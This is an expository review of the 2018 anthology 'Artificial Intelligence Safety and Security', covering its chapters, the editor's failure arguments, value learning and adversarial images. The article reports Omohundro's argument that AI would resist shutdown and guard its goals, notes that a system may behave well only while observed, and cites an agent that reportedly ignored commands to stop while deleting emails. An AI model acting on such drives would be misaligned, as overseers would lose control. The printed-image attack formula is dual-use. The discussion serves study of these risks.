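# Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security (2018), the anthology edited by Roman Yampolskiy

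## The book, its contributors and its editor's argument

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018) is an anthology of 28 chapters about how artificial intelligence could do harm and how people might prevent it. Its editor, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, reprinted 11 texts from 2000 to 2017 and added 17 new ones. The subjects range from robot software to world government.

AI safety aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whatever the reason. AI security protects AI systems against people who attack or misuse them. Much in the book also depends on how capable a system is. A narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or sorting mail, and every working system was narrow when the book came out. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do most intellectual tasks a person can, without being redesigned for each one, and a superintelligence would be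 far more capable than people at nearly all of them.

Chapman & Hall/CRC, part of Taylor & Francis, published it in the summer of 2018; the website ODBMS.org lists Yampolskiy (2018) with the date 23 August. Catalogues disagree about the year. The British Library has the book as Yampolskiy (2018), the library of East Carolina University as Yampolskiy (2019), and both mean the same edition, of xxix + 443 pages. (The publisher's figure of 474 pages includes the front matter.)

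Yampolskiy was then a tenured associate professor at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, where he had founded the Cyber Security Lab and still ran it. His fields included behavioral biometrics, the identification of people by the way they act. He also lays claim to the name of the field. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, report that he coined "AI safety" in 2010 as shorthand for "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", though they note an article from 1995 with "Safe AI" in its title. (The second author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.)

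### The two parts and their authors

Part I, "Concerns of Luminaries", holds the reprints in order of date, beginning with Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*.

| Original date | Author | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems | Why the Future Doesn't Need Us |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil, inventor | The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR |
| 2008 | Stephen Omohundro, computer scientist | The Basic AI Drives |
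| 2011 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence |
| 2015 | Max Tegmark, physicist | Friendly Artificial Intelligence: The Physics Challenge |
| 2015 | K. Eric Drexler, nanotechnology theorist | MDL Intelligence Distillation |
| 2016 | Nate Soares, AI safety researcher | The Value Learning Problem |
| 2016 | Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, machine-learning researchers | Adversarial Examples in the Physical World |
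| 2016 | David Brin, science-fiction novelist | How Might AI Come About? |
| 2017 | Matt Chessen, US diplomat | The MADCOM Future |
| 2017 | Nick Bostrom | Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development |

Value alignment means making an AI's goals match what people value. One way to attempt this is value learning, in which the AI infers human values from data, so nobody has to write them in by hand. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misjudge it.

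Part II, "Responses of Scholars", consists of the seventeen new chapters. The heading is loose, because the contributors do not answer the luminaries one by one. Readers can take the chapters in any order.

| Field | Authors in Part II, with chapter numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Computer science | Riley Edmunds, Noah Golmant, Humza Iqbal, Phillip Kuznetsov, Raul Puri, Shannon Shih and Ted Xiao (17); Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and K. Brent Venable (18) |
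| Robotics and cybernetics | David Portugal, Miguel A. Santos, Samuel Pereira and Micael S. Couceiro (20); Kevin Warwick (28) |
| Mathematics and statistics | Edward Frenkel (13); Olle Häggström (14) |
| Psychology and neuroscience | Seth Herd, Stephen J. Read and Randall O'Reilly (15) |
| Economics and political science | James D. Miller (19); Mahendra Prasad (21); Maurizio Tinnirello (23) |
| Philosophy and ethics of technology | Steven Umbrello and Angelo F. De Bellis (26); Mark Walker (27) |
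| Study of catastrophic risks | Kaj Sotala (22); Phil Torres (24); Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger (25) |
| Others | Gus Bekdash (12); David J. Jilk, entrepreneur (15, 16) |

The book has 46 chapter authors, counting Bostrom and Jilk once each although both appear twice. Yampolskiy, who wrote the preface, brings the total to 47. Reviewers have given both figures. Häggström (2018), in *An essential collection on AI safety and security*, gives 47, while J. Beidler of the University of Scranton gives 46. The Bengio in the list is Samy, then at Google, not his brother Yoshua, the neural-network pioneer who later led the International AI Safety Report.

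The book opens with a warning from Joy and a reply from Kurzweil. Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and got part of Kurzweil's next book to read. The passage that troubled him most described people drifting into such dependence on machines that they could no longer switch them off. Its author turned out to be Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom Joy calls criminally insane but whose reasoning he felt he had to confront. Joy fears robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the "GNR" of Kurzweil's title), largely because their products may copy themselves, and he wants scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

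Kurzweil would rather build defenses, such as an immune system of self-replicating nanorobots to counter runaway ones. He thinks nobody can control a superior intelligence, and he hopes that machines which develop inside human society will reflect its values.

Brin describes several ways AI might arise, including as child-like robots fostered by human families. Bekdash looks to human nature for guidance. He compares human intelligence with what he calls gene intelligence, roughly the intelligence of evolution, and derives 22 principles for AI from the arrangements that have kept people reasonably safe for one another.

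Frenkel's chapter is a memoir. He describes how he dissociated after a trauma, what that did to his life as a mathematician, and why he wants the people who program AI to be of sound mind. As a warning, he cites Germanwings flight 9525, which a depressed co-pilot flew into a mountain. Häggström asks whether a machine could still do harm if it could only answer yes-or-no questions and its keepers reset it after each answer. Warwick closes the book by rebutting the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued in 1994 that computers cannot understand as people do. Warwick replies that machines will understand in their own way.

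### Why Yampolskiy thinks AI safety is harder than computer security

Few of the anthology's contributors are security specialists, and the case for thinking about AI as a security engineer would is mostly the editor's own. According to Beidler, Yampolskiy's preface reviews the history of AI, focusing on its failures and how people might have prevented them. The argument is in the 2016 paper, and Yampolskiy repeated it in a journal article, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), three months after the book. The publisher's description of the anthology opens with two sentences from the end of the 2016 paper, so the paper is probably a fair guide to what the editor had in mind.

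He begins with the claim that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He admits that this may look trivial but thinks it is useful for predicting failures. For example, joke-writing software will sometimes fail to be funny, hiring software will pick poor performers, and a robot explorer on Mars will misjudge the ground and fall into a crater. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker divide such failures into failures in learning and failures in use. A system may learn something that only correlates with what its designers wanted, as in the often repeated and possibly apocryphal story of a program meant to recognize tanks that had learned to distinguish the backgrounds instead. The designers may also reward the wrong thing, as they did with an agent that rode a bicycle in circles around its target and another that kept touching a soccer ball to collect credit for possession. Yampolskiy and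 Spellchecker argue that an AGI would have all the failures of narrow systems, more from their combination, and some new ones.

Yampolskiy's next premise is his "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system eventually fails: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." He supports it with a long list of breached safeguards, from picked locks and prison breaks to hacked networks and broken cryptographic protocols, rather than with a mathematical proof. He also argues that humans are general intelligences, and that millennia of law, religion, education and punishment have not produced one who is guaranteed to be safe. This is also why he doubts that value learning would make an AI safe.

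He then compares the consequences of failure in cybersecurity, narrow AI and superintelligence. When a cybersecurity system fails, someone loses money or privacy, perhaps a life, and the defenders get another chance. He considers failures of narrow AI similarly serious, but a single failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. Ordinary ways of testing are also unavailable, because no company can give an almost-finished superintelligence to beta testers to find its faults.

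Yampolskiy argues that cybersecurity can aim for fewer successful attacks, but AI safety has to aim for none, which he considers unattainable. He expects at most a "probabilistically safe" system, partly because there are limits on what anyone can prove about a program that keeps changing itself (Jilk's second chapter proves one such limit). He took the same position on a podcast about a week after the book was published. In *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, Danaylov (2018) summarizes him as saying that progress makes AI "safer" at best, not "safe".

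### The timeline of failures

The evidence for the first premise is a timeline of sixteen failures.

| Year | Failures in the 2016 paper |
| --- | --- |
| 1959 | The General Problem Solver could not solve real-world problems |
| 1982 | A program for making discoveries discovered how to cheat |
| 1983 | A nuclear early-warning system gave a false alarm |
| 2010 | Stock-trading software caused a "flash crash" |
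| 2011 | An electronic assistant, on hearing "call me an ambulance", began to address the user as Ambulance |
| 2013 | Neural networks saw objects in images of noise |
| 2015 | An email program drafted inappropriate replies; a factory robot killed a man; an image tagger labeled Black people as gorillas; a filter let adult content through |
| 2016 | A program for predicting reoffending showed racial bias; computer-game characters designed unauthorized superweapons; a patrol robot ran into a child; a champion Go program lost a game; a self-driving car had a fatal crash; a Twitter chatbot turned abusive |

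Yampolskiy listed only accidents caused by the system's intended intelligence, and only the first case of each kind. He excluded hacking and other deliberate acts. Even so, he found an "exponential trend".

That trend is weak evidence. Ten of the sixteen entries date from 2015 and 2016, which were the easiest years to remember when he compiled the list, and he thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for sending him examples. The selection is not strict either. The paper excludes deaths from industrial robots because the robots' intelligence played no part in them, but its list includes a parts-handling robot that grabbed and killed a man. Yampolskiy later wrote a version for general readers with twenty entries, *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (Mind Matters, 2020). None of the four additions is later than 2016, so the longer list doesn't show what happened after he made his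 forecast.

### How well the premises hold

If a safeguard fails with probability p each time somebody relies on it, independently of the other times, the chance that it survives n uses is (1 − p)^n. This shrinks toward zero as n grows, however small p is. In that sense, Yampolskiy is right that safeguards eventually fail. But many systems have a limited life. If p is one in a million and the owner retires the system after a thousand uses, the chance of no failure is about 99.9 percent. Even with no time limit, a safeguard may never fail if its risk falls fast enough. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly risks add up to 2 percent, so the safeguard has at least a 98 percent chance of never failing.

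Yampolskiy could answer that the engineer's estimate of p may mean little, because an attacker looks for the use that breaks the system rather than choosing uses at random. He could add that a superintelligence is unlikely to be retired after a thousand uses. But he would still need to show that the yearly risk stays high, and a list of locks that have been picked can't show that, because there could be a great many others that nobody ever picked. "Just wait longer" makes the claim impossible to refute, since no record of success, however long, could count against it.

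Failing at a task is also different from doing harm. The Go program in the timeline is AlphaGo, which lost one game but won the match four to one, and the same paper lists that victory among the milestones of progress. If one lost game counts as a failure to do X, the first premise is true of nearly everything, and it has no bearing on catastrophe without the further premise that the failure will be in the part that keeps people safe. The claim that an AGI inherits the failures of every narrow system does not supply that premise, because a more capable system may not make the old mistakes.

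Yampolskiy says safety is all or nothing: either people have a safe and controlled superintelligence or they do not. That may be true of the outcome, but the chance of a safe outcome can vary, and "probabilistically safe" describes that chance. Reducing the risk of losing everything from one in ten to one in a million would be enormously valuable, even though it would still fall short of his standard. He also complains that about 100 people worked on safety in 2016, while some 10,000 were building intelligent machines, and this complaint makes sense only if partial success counts for something. His argument is a reason to doubt guarantees of safety, but not a reason to stop trying to reduce the risk.

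The premise that there is only one chance is harder to judge because it depends on what comes before a superintelligence. Yampolskiy mostly contrasts narrow AI, where people learn from mistakes, with a superintelligence, where they cannot, but there are now systems in between. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a case from February 2026 in which an AI agent, OpenClaw, reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite her commands to stop. That failure was not catastrophic, and people could study it afterwards. The main disagreement is over whether such lessons carry over to a far more capable system. Yampolskiy is pessimistic because, he argues, nobody knows what to test for or what would count as an edge case for a general intelligence.

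### The forecast against the incident counts

Yampolskiy predicted in 2016, and again in the 2018 article, that AI failures would steadily become more frequent and more serious. Researchers usually check this against the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. A separate OECD monitor gathers news reports automatically and has broader coverage. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

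So reported incidents have risen steeply, but this doesn't show whether AI fails more often per use, since the use of AI has grown too. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that divides incidents by a measure of exposure, such as the miles self-driving cars drive in California, and uses Google search data to distinguish real changes in risk from bursts of attention. Editors also influence which incidents are recorded. Atherton explains that the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo partly because he searched the local press for older cases.

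The mix of incidents is a bigger problem for the forecast. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts the database's reports with a language model and warns that its results are only indicative, finds that the share of incidents people caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell, though the number of such failures may still have risen because the total grew so much. Around half of the reports now concern systems that generate video, voices or images. When a swindler clones a daughter's voice, the software works as designed, and Yampolskiy's timeline would have excluded the case as deliberate. His 2016 forecast did cover "malevolent AI incidents" alongside failures, and that part has held up better than the rule that an AI designed to do X will fail to do X.

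The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that incidents with moderate or severe harm of several kinds have increased each year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. This supports Yampolskiy on the number of serious incidents, but it doesn't show whether the typical incident has become more serious.

### Accidents, attacks and the meaning of "safety"

Deliberate harm is hard to place in Yampolskiy's scheme because he measures safety in attacks. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose separating safety from security by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm, and security deals with adversaries. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that Bob can tell when noise on the line has garbled it. The checksum is useless against Eve, who can change the text and compute a new one.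 Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to guard against her. By the same test, a self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but open to hackers, and a medical system may be secure against data theft but give biased advice.

Yampolskiy blurs this line on purpose. He considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind and holds that a safety mechanism that cannot resist malicious people does not work at all. Lin and colleagues partly agree, because a hijacked car can crash, but they want separate tools for separate problems.

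Their division between safety and security works poorly for the case that worries Yampolskiy most, a superintelligence with the wrong goals. They class this as a safety problem because no human attacker is involved. Yet if the system looked for ways around its own safeguards, it would behave like an adversary rather than a random fault, and the engineers would need the tools of security. "Zero attacks" is a reasonable way to state the goal for that case, but it is a strange conclusion to draw from the timeline, which deliberately excludes attacks.

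## The chapters on giving an AI the right values

Eleven of the 28 chapters are mainly about what goals an AI should have and how people could give it those goals. Yudkowsky explained why this matters in Edge's essay collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). If an extremely powerful mind is around, he wrote, "what it wants is probably what will happen."

### How a harmless goal leads to harm

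Omohundro argues in his chapter that almost any goal gives a capable AI the same few reasons to behave badly. His usual example is a chess robot. It can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. He derives several more "drives" this way in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the same paper. Extra computers, energy and matter would help the robot play chess, so it would try to get them, even if they belonged to someone else. Better algorithms would help in every later game, so it would try to improve itself. And a future version that preferred checkers would play less chess, so the robot would guard its goal against change.

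All this assumes that the AI pursues its goal consistently, and Omohundro explains why it would come to do so. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such circular preferences. In the limit, it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Omohundro allows a few exceptions to the claim that a system will protect its goals from change. For example, it might add a taste for revenge to deter enemies.

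Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew can explain the argument to friends, while some adults at his lectures stood up and screamed at him. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program searches only among chess moves, which do not include unplugging, and that its goal has no meaning outside the space its designers defined. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro means a robot that models the wider world, including its own off switch. The post also discusses programs with a wider search space. The blogger at Bayesian Investor, in a December 2018 review of Yampolskiy's anthology, likewise thinks that Omohundro took broad goals for granted, but considers it nearly certain that people will someday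 build AIs to which his warnings apply.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what people would owe artificial minds, as well as how to make them behave. They hold that a mind's moral status should depend on whether it can feel and whether it has higher capacities such as self-awareness, not on whether it runs on neurons or silicon or how it came into existence. Some of their questions have no human precedent, such as whether a very fast digital mind sentenced to four years in prison should serve four years by the clock, which might feel like millennia, or four years as it experiences them, which might be over in days. They also warn against locking the morality of one period into a machine, and imagine that Archimedes had built a long-lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece.

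### Learning values from examples

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), which the anthology reprints in its 2016 revision, Soares explains why programmers can't simply write the right values into an AI. Telling a superintelligence to cure cancer without harming the patient doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Or suppose programmers train a program to recognize happy faces and voices, then tell a superintelligence to produce as many as possible. The easiest way is to build huge numbers of tiny puppets that set off the recognizer. If the programmers then required real humans, the AI might drug those humans. If they forbade drugs, it might stimulate the brain directly. Each fix rules out one method, but the AI is still maximizing the number of faces and voices that the program recognizes as happy.

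A maximizer tends to push anything its goal leaves out to an extreme, and designers can't list in advance everything the goal should include. Soares cites an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby machines.

He compares the alternative to how programs learn to recognize cats from labeled pictures, even though nobody can write down a rule for what a cat looks like. A value learner would build a model of the world, predict the outcome of each available action, rate those outcomes, and take the action with the highest-rated outcome. People would label examples of outcomes as good or bad, and it would adjust its ratings with each label.

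The labels can also leave things out. If they cover happy and suffering people but no puppets, the system may learn that anything that looks happy is good. Soares would like it to notice such gaps and ask about them, but it might ask many questions about irrelevant details, such as wind patterns, before asking whether people need brains. The gaps have grown with the technology. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can list all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model, so there is no fully aligned end state.

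A second difficulty follows from Omohundro's argument. If the system currently rates puppets highly and predicts that more training would lower that rating, it has a reason to remove its own learning mechanism. Soares wants the system to be corrigible, meaning it doesn't resist correction, but says that nobody had a complete proposal for this. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong describes the same problem, in which an agent that already has values may manipulate the process of learning new ones. He reports a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to possible sets of values, but thinks this design may be too restrictive.

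Soares also considers a system that works out what its operators want by modeling them. In his example, an operator's friend has to go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend, report that all is well and spend the savings on the operator. If the operator believed the report, he might be happier with the second course. A system could also change the operator to make his wishes easier to satisfy. Ten years later, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) still lists as a known problem that many different values can produce the same behavior, and adds that people never get to show how they feel about many of the outcomes they care about.

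### Diamonds and souls

Even a simple goal can lose its meaning when the AI learns more about the world. Soares imagines programmers who want an AI to make diamond. The entry *Ontology identification problem* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that this goal is attractive because the amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmers label their examples by that number and write a tool that finds the atoms in the AI's model of the world.

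Then the AI discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing labeled "atom", so the tool finds no carbon. Suppose the AI gives the new physics a probability of 99.9 percent and the old physics 0.1 percent. Every plan scores zero under the new physics, so a plan that would make d diamonds under the old physics has an expected score of 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × d. The AI therefore chooses between plans using only the theory it considers almost certainly false.

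A person would see at once that a nucleus with six protons is carbon. The AI may know this too, but the knowledge helps only if something connects it to the goal. Soares suggests that the system could reinterpret its training examples whenever its model of the world improved, though he thinks putting this into practice needs new ideas.

*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) describes an AI that is programmed to maximize the number of human souls that go to heaven and then concludes that there are no souls. This goal seems impossible to reinterpret, because the new physics contains nothing like what people meant by a soul, whereas it still contains what they meant by diamond. Tegmark worries that "meaning" and "life" could also turn out to correspond to nothing once an AI describes everything as an arrangement of particles. The Bayesian Investor reviewer finds the soul scenario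 unlikely, but agrees that human values are so complex that any attempt to encode them would run similar risks.

### Measuring the distance between a preference and a principle

Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable take on a narrower task that a program can carry out. They describe a person's preferences and an ethical principle in the same form, then measure how far apart the two are.

The form is a CP-net (conditional preference network), a compact record of preferences in which the best choice for one feature may depend on another. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018), the technical paper behind the chapter, gives the example of someone who prefers red wine to white if there is meat. Each such preference is between options that are otherwise identical.

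Suppose a car buyer prefers convertibles to sedans, red to blue for a convertible, and blue to red for a sedan. Together, these preferences rank all four cars, and therefore all six pairs of cars: red convertible > blue convertible > blue sedan > red sedan. A principle that has the same color preferences but puts sedans first gives the ranking blue sedan > red sedan > red convertible > blue convertible.

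| Pair | Higher for the buyer | Higher under the principle | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red convertible, blue convertible | Red convertible | Red convertible | 0 |
| Blue sedan, red sedan | Blue sedan | Blue sedan | 0 |
| Red convertible, blue sedan | Red convertible | Blue sedan | 1 |
| Red convertible, red sedan | Red convertible | Red sedan | 1 |
| Blue convertible, blue sedan | Blue convertible | Blue sedan | 1 |
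| Blue convertible, red sedan | Blue convertible | Red sedan | 1 |

The distance is 4 out of 6, or about 0.67. It would be 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones.

Many CP-nets leave some pairs unranked. If a second buyer prefers convertibles to sedans, and red to blue for either kind of car, the CP-net doesn't rank a blue convertible against a red sedan. Loreggia and colleagues score such a pair 0 if it is unranked in both CP-nets. If it is unranked in only one, they add a penalty p, which is less than 1. It is also at least 0.5, because with a smaller p, a detour through a third CP-net could be shorter than the direct distance. They divide the total by the number of pairs that at least one of the CP-nets ranks. The second buyer reverses four of the principle's pairs and leaves one unranked, so with p = 0.5 the distance is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75.

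Comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical. With n features of two values each, there are 2^n options and 2^(n−1) × (2^n − 1) pairs, which is 6 for two features but 130,816 for nine. Loreggia and colleagues prove that no fast method can tell in every case whether the distance is zero, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They therefore estimate the distance directly from the statements. They put the features in a fixed order, here body before color, which settles every open pair, and add up how many pairs each differing statement reverses. For the first buyer, only the statement about the body differs, and it reverses four pairs, so the estimate matches the exact distance. For the second buyer, the method gives 5 out of 6, because it ranks the blue convertible above the red sedan and counts a full reversal where the exact distance counts only 0.5.

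They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated CP-nets of each size from two to nine features. With nine features, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute and the approximation 27 milliseconds. The approximation misjudged which of two CP-nets was closer to a third about 9 percent of the time, and a variant that needs no shared order of features did so about 13 percent of the time. They had no real data, so these error rates are weak evidence of how well the method would work on actual moral principles. *CPMetric* (2018) describes a later attempt to train a neural network to estimate the distance.

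In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe an agent that follows the person's preferences if the distance is below a threshold. Otherwise, it goes down the person's ranking until it finds an option close enough to the principle by a second threshold. With strict thresholds, the agent in the first example would skip both convertibles and buy the blue sedan, which is third for the buyer and first under the principle. In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, Loreggia (2018) reports experiments in which following the principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the person's own standards.

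The method has the merit of being explicit, but its measure of distance between rankings counts every pair of options equally. Two rankings of 512 options could differ only in the order of the top two, which is one pair in 130,816. The agent would then treat the preferences as close enough and choose the person's favorite, even though the principle ranks it second. A ranking also can't show whether the second option is monstrous or nearly as good as the first.

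Preferences may also be the wrong thing to measure. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the common assumption that aligning a machine with people's preferences aligns it with their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and are negotiated by everyone concerned. This criticism applies only partly to Loreggia and colleagues, because they keep the principle separate from the preferences. But somebody has to supply the principle, and Rossi and Mattei leave open who should.

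### Whose values count

Prasad draws on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual views into a decision. He asks who has standing, meaning whose values should influence the AI, and whether that includes people who can't speak for themselves, such as the dead or future posthumans. He also asks how to measure and combine those values.

Combining people's preferences is hard even when everyone is honest. If one voter ranks A > B > C, another B > C > A and a third C > A > B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no way of combining rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Prasad suggests a four-stage procedure for writing a constitution for a superintelligence, using the most robust voting methods for the highest-stakes decisions. He would also add some randomness to the voting,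 so that people gain less by misstating their views.

The Bayesian Investor reviewer doesn't see why a superintelligence would need voting. In the reviewer's view, it could estimate how much each person would gain from each option, find arrangements that at least 95 percent of people accept, and usually reduce what remained to a choice between two options, where Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. This is a fair objection to the voting rules, but it is weaker on the question of standing, because an AI can't add up everyone's gains until someone has decided who "everyone" is. Soares asks whether children, animals and future people count, and considers this a philosophical problem.

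Prasad's third question already applies to today's language models. Developers tune them on people's choices between pairs of answers, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that the leading methods assume a single set of preferences although users differ. It is therefore unclear whether the resulting models satisfy users even on average. Suppose, for example, that 60 users prefer short answers by 1 point each and 40 prefer long ones by 3 points each. Short answers would win a vote by 60 to 40, but long ones would do twice as much good, 120 points against 60.

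### Drift, stakeholders, consequences and addictions

Herd, Read, O'Reilly and Jilk doubt that an AI will keep the goal it is given. They argue that its motives may drift as it learns, and so may the concepts in which its designers stated the goal, as in the diamond case. They also see a trade-off between guarding against drift and guarding against hacking. The Bayesian Investor reviewer is less worried, because an AI that starts out approximately right would use its growing wisdom to make later changes more safely. This is plausible if "approximately right" includes wanting to be corrected, which Soares says nobody knows how to build into an AI.

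Umbrello and De Bellis recommend value-sensitive design, in which designers identify everyone a technology will affect, find out what those people value, and keep revising the design as new concerns appear. The method depends on designers being able to revise the system.

Walker argues that AI safety researchers should prefer consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, to deontology, which judges them by duties such as never treating a person merely as a means. Soares's puppets and Omohundro's chess robot, from earlier chapters, give some reason to hesitate. Both involve a machine that considers only results, and a duty not to kidnap people would at least rule out some of the worst plans.

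Miller borrows the economists' idea of a beneficial addiction, an activity that becomes more rewarding the more one does it. A superintelligence that enjoyed mathematics might use it to improve itself, and so get even more out of mathematics. Miller thinks a superintelligence would seek out such addictions, and he wants researchers to find ones that promote human welfare. The Bayesian Investor reviewer thinks this would matter only under rather bizarre assumptions about which parts of an AI's goals people can influence. If people could make an AI addicted to human welfare, they could presumably give it that goal directly.

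### Capable systems without long-term goals

Drexler tries to avoid having to give a superintelligence the right goals for the whole future. He would distill intelligence by looking for the shortest program that can still improve itself without limit ("MDL" in his title stands for minimum description length). A short program has little room for knowledge of the world, and people could add only the information a particular task required. He presents this as a transitional measure that would let researchers use very capable AI to work on a permanent solution.

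The Bayesian Investor reviewer considers this chapter probably the most important in the book, though "frustratingly cryptic", and explains it with the example of Google Translate. The program's goal covers only the next sentence it produces, and neither money nor protection from being switched off would help it achieve that. If engineers could build powerful systems out of such parts, Omohundro's drives would not arise.

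Such systems may not be powerful enough. The reviewer expects a number of safety researchers to think they wouldn't be, but he would try the idea even if it had only a 50 percent chance of producing human-level AI, because the risk is small. He thought in 2018 that persuading developers to stay on the safe side would take "slightly less than heroic effort" if the approach looked competitive. Developers have since put a great deal of work into agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and Ahmed and colleagues count unauthorized actions by AI agents among the harms people now discuss. This suggests that customers want more agency than Drexler's plan allows, though it doesn't refute him, since a long task is still far narrower than a goal for the whole future.

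### The Safe Human Problem

Yampolskiy doubts value learning because, he argues, nobody has yet produced a reliably safe human. He and Spellchecker call people "trivial examples of a solution to the Value Learning Problem", since people already have human values. Yet people lie, steal and kill, usually to the extent they can get away with it, and dictators, who can get away with the most, do the most harm. They argue that making an AGI safe reduces to making a particular human safe, which they call the Safe Human Problem.

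The reduction doesn't support the paper's conclusion that AI safety is out of reach because human safety is. If AI safety reduces to human safety, then a way to make humans safe would also make AI safe. The conclusion requires the converse, that a method for making AI safe would also work on humans. The paper comes close to arguing this when it notes that changing a person's DNA is possible in theory. But programmers can already copy an AI, retrain it and compare the versions, and nobody can do this with a person.

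People are also a poor example of value learning in Soares's sense. He wants a system that understands what other people value and is built to pursue it, whereas a thief may understand his victim's interests perfectly well but acts on his own. Soares makes a similar point about evolution when he notes that people know sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

Yampolskiy's point about dictators is harder to answer. An AI that learned its values from what people do would also learn how they behave when they have power. Soares considers having an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, but warns that a powerful search for persuasive moral arguments could find some that are wrong. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker add that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and that an intelligent machine might discard its friendliness as a bias,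 as some people discard the religion they grew up with. Omohundro argues that a system with a clearly defined goal has a reason to keep it, which offers some protection against this but would also make the system keep a bad goal.

Soares wants corrigibility, transparency and other precautions as well as value learning, which he never claims is sufficient. These measures would not satisfy Yampolskiy's demand for zero failures, but the two agree that testing is not enough, since a system that knows it is being observed may behave well until it is released. Soares argues for value learning because the other precautions can only prevent a disaster, and people who want a superintelligence to cure cancer also need it to know what they would count as a cure.

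## The chapters on security and on paths to catastrophe

Ten chapters are about attacks on AI systems, the limits of what anyone can prove about them, or the ways AI might lead to a catastrophe.

### Printed images that fool a classifier

Someone who can edit an image file can fool many image classifiers, but robots and security cameras get their input from physical objects. In 2016 nobody knew whether adversarial examples would still work when seen through a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested this with an office printer and a phone in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016).

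Their simplest attack, the "fast" method, uses the cost function that trained the classifier. The cost is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. For each color value in the image, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the cost, then shifts every value by the same small amount ε in that direction:

altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the cost)

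Color values run from 0 to 255, and the largest ε used in the printed images was 16, which people see as faint noise if they notice it at all. Two slower methods change the image in many small steps. The basic iterative method repeatedly increases the classifier's loss on the correct label, while the least-likely-class method moves the image toward the label the classifier rates least likely, so a dog might be classified as an airplane.

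For each method and each ε, they picked 102 images at random, printed clean and altered versions, and photographed the pages by hand in normal indoor light. Software cropped the pictures out of the photos, and the classifier labeled them. These are the shares it got wrong with ε = 16:

| Method | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of clean prints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 63.7% | 63.6% | 20.2% |
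| Basic iterative | 71.6% | 51.0% | 27.1% |
| Least likely class | 99.0% | 40.0% | 28.9% |

The last column matters because photographing a page causes some errors by itself. The fast method worked just as well after its images were printed and photographed. The least-likely-class method worked almost perfectly on files, but its photographed prints caused only 11 percentage points more errors than clean ones did. Kurakin and colleagues think its changes are so subtle that printing and photographing destroy them.

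They also tested a more selective attacker, who prints only images that already fool the classifier with at least 80 percent confidence. Errors rose to 95 percent with the fast method but fell to 40 percent with the basic iterative method, apparently because the confident mistakes it produced depended on fine detail.

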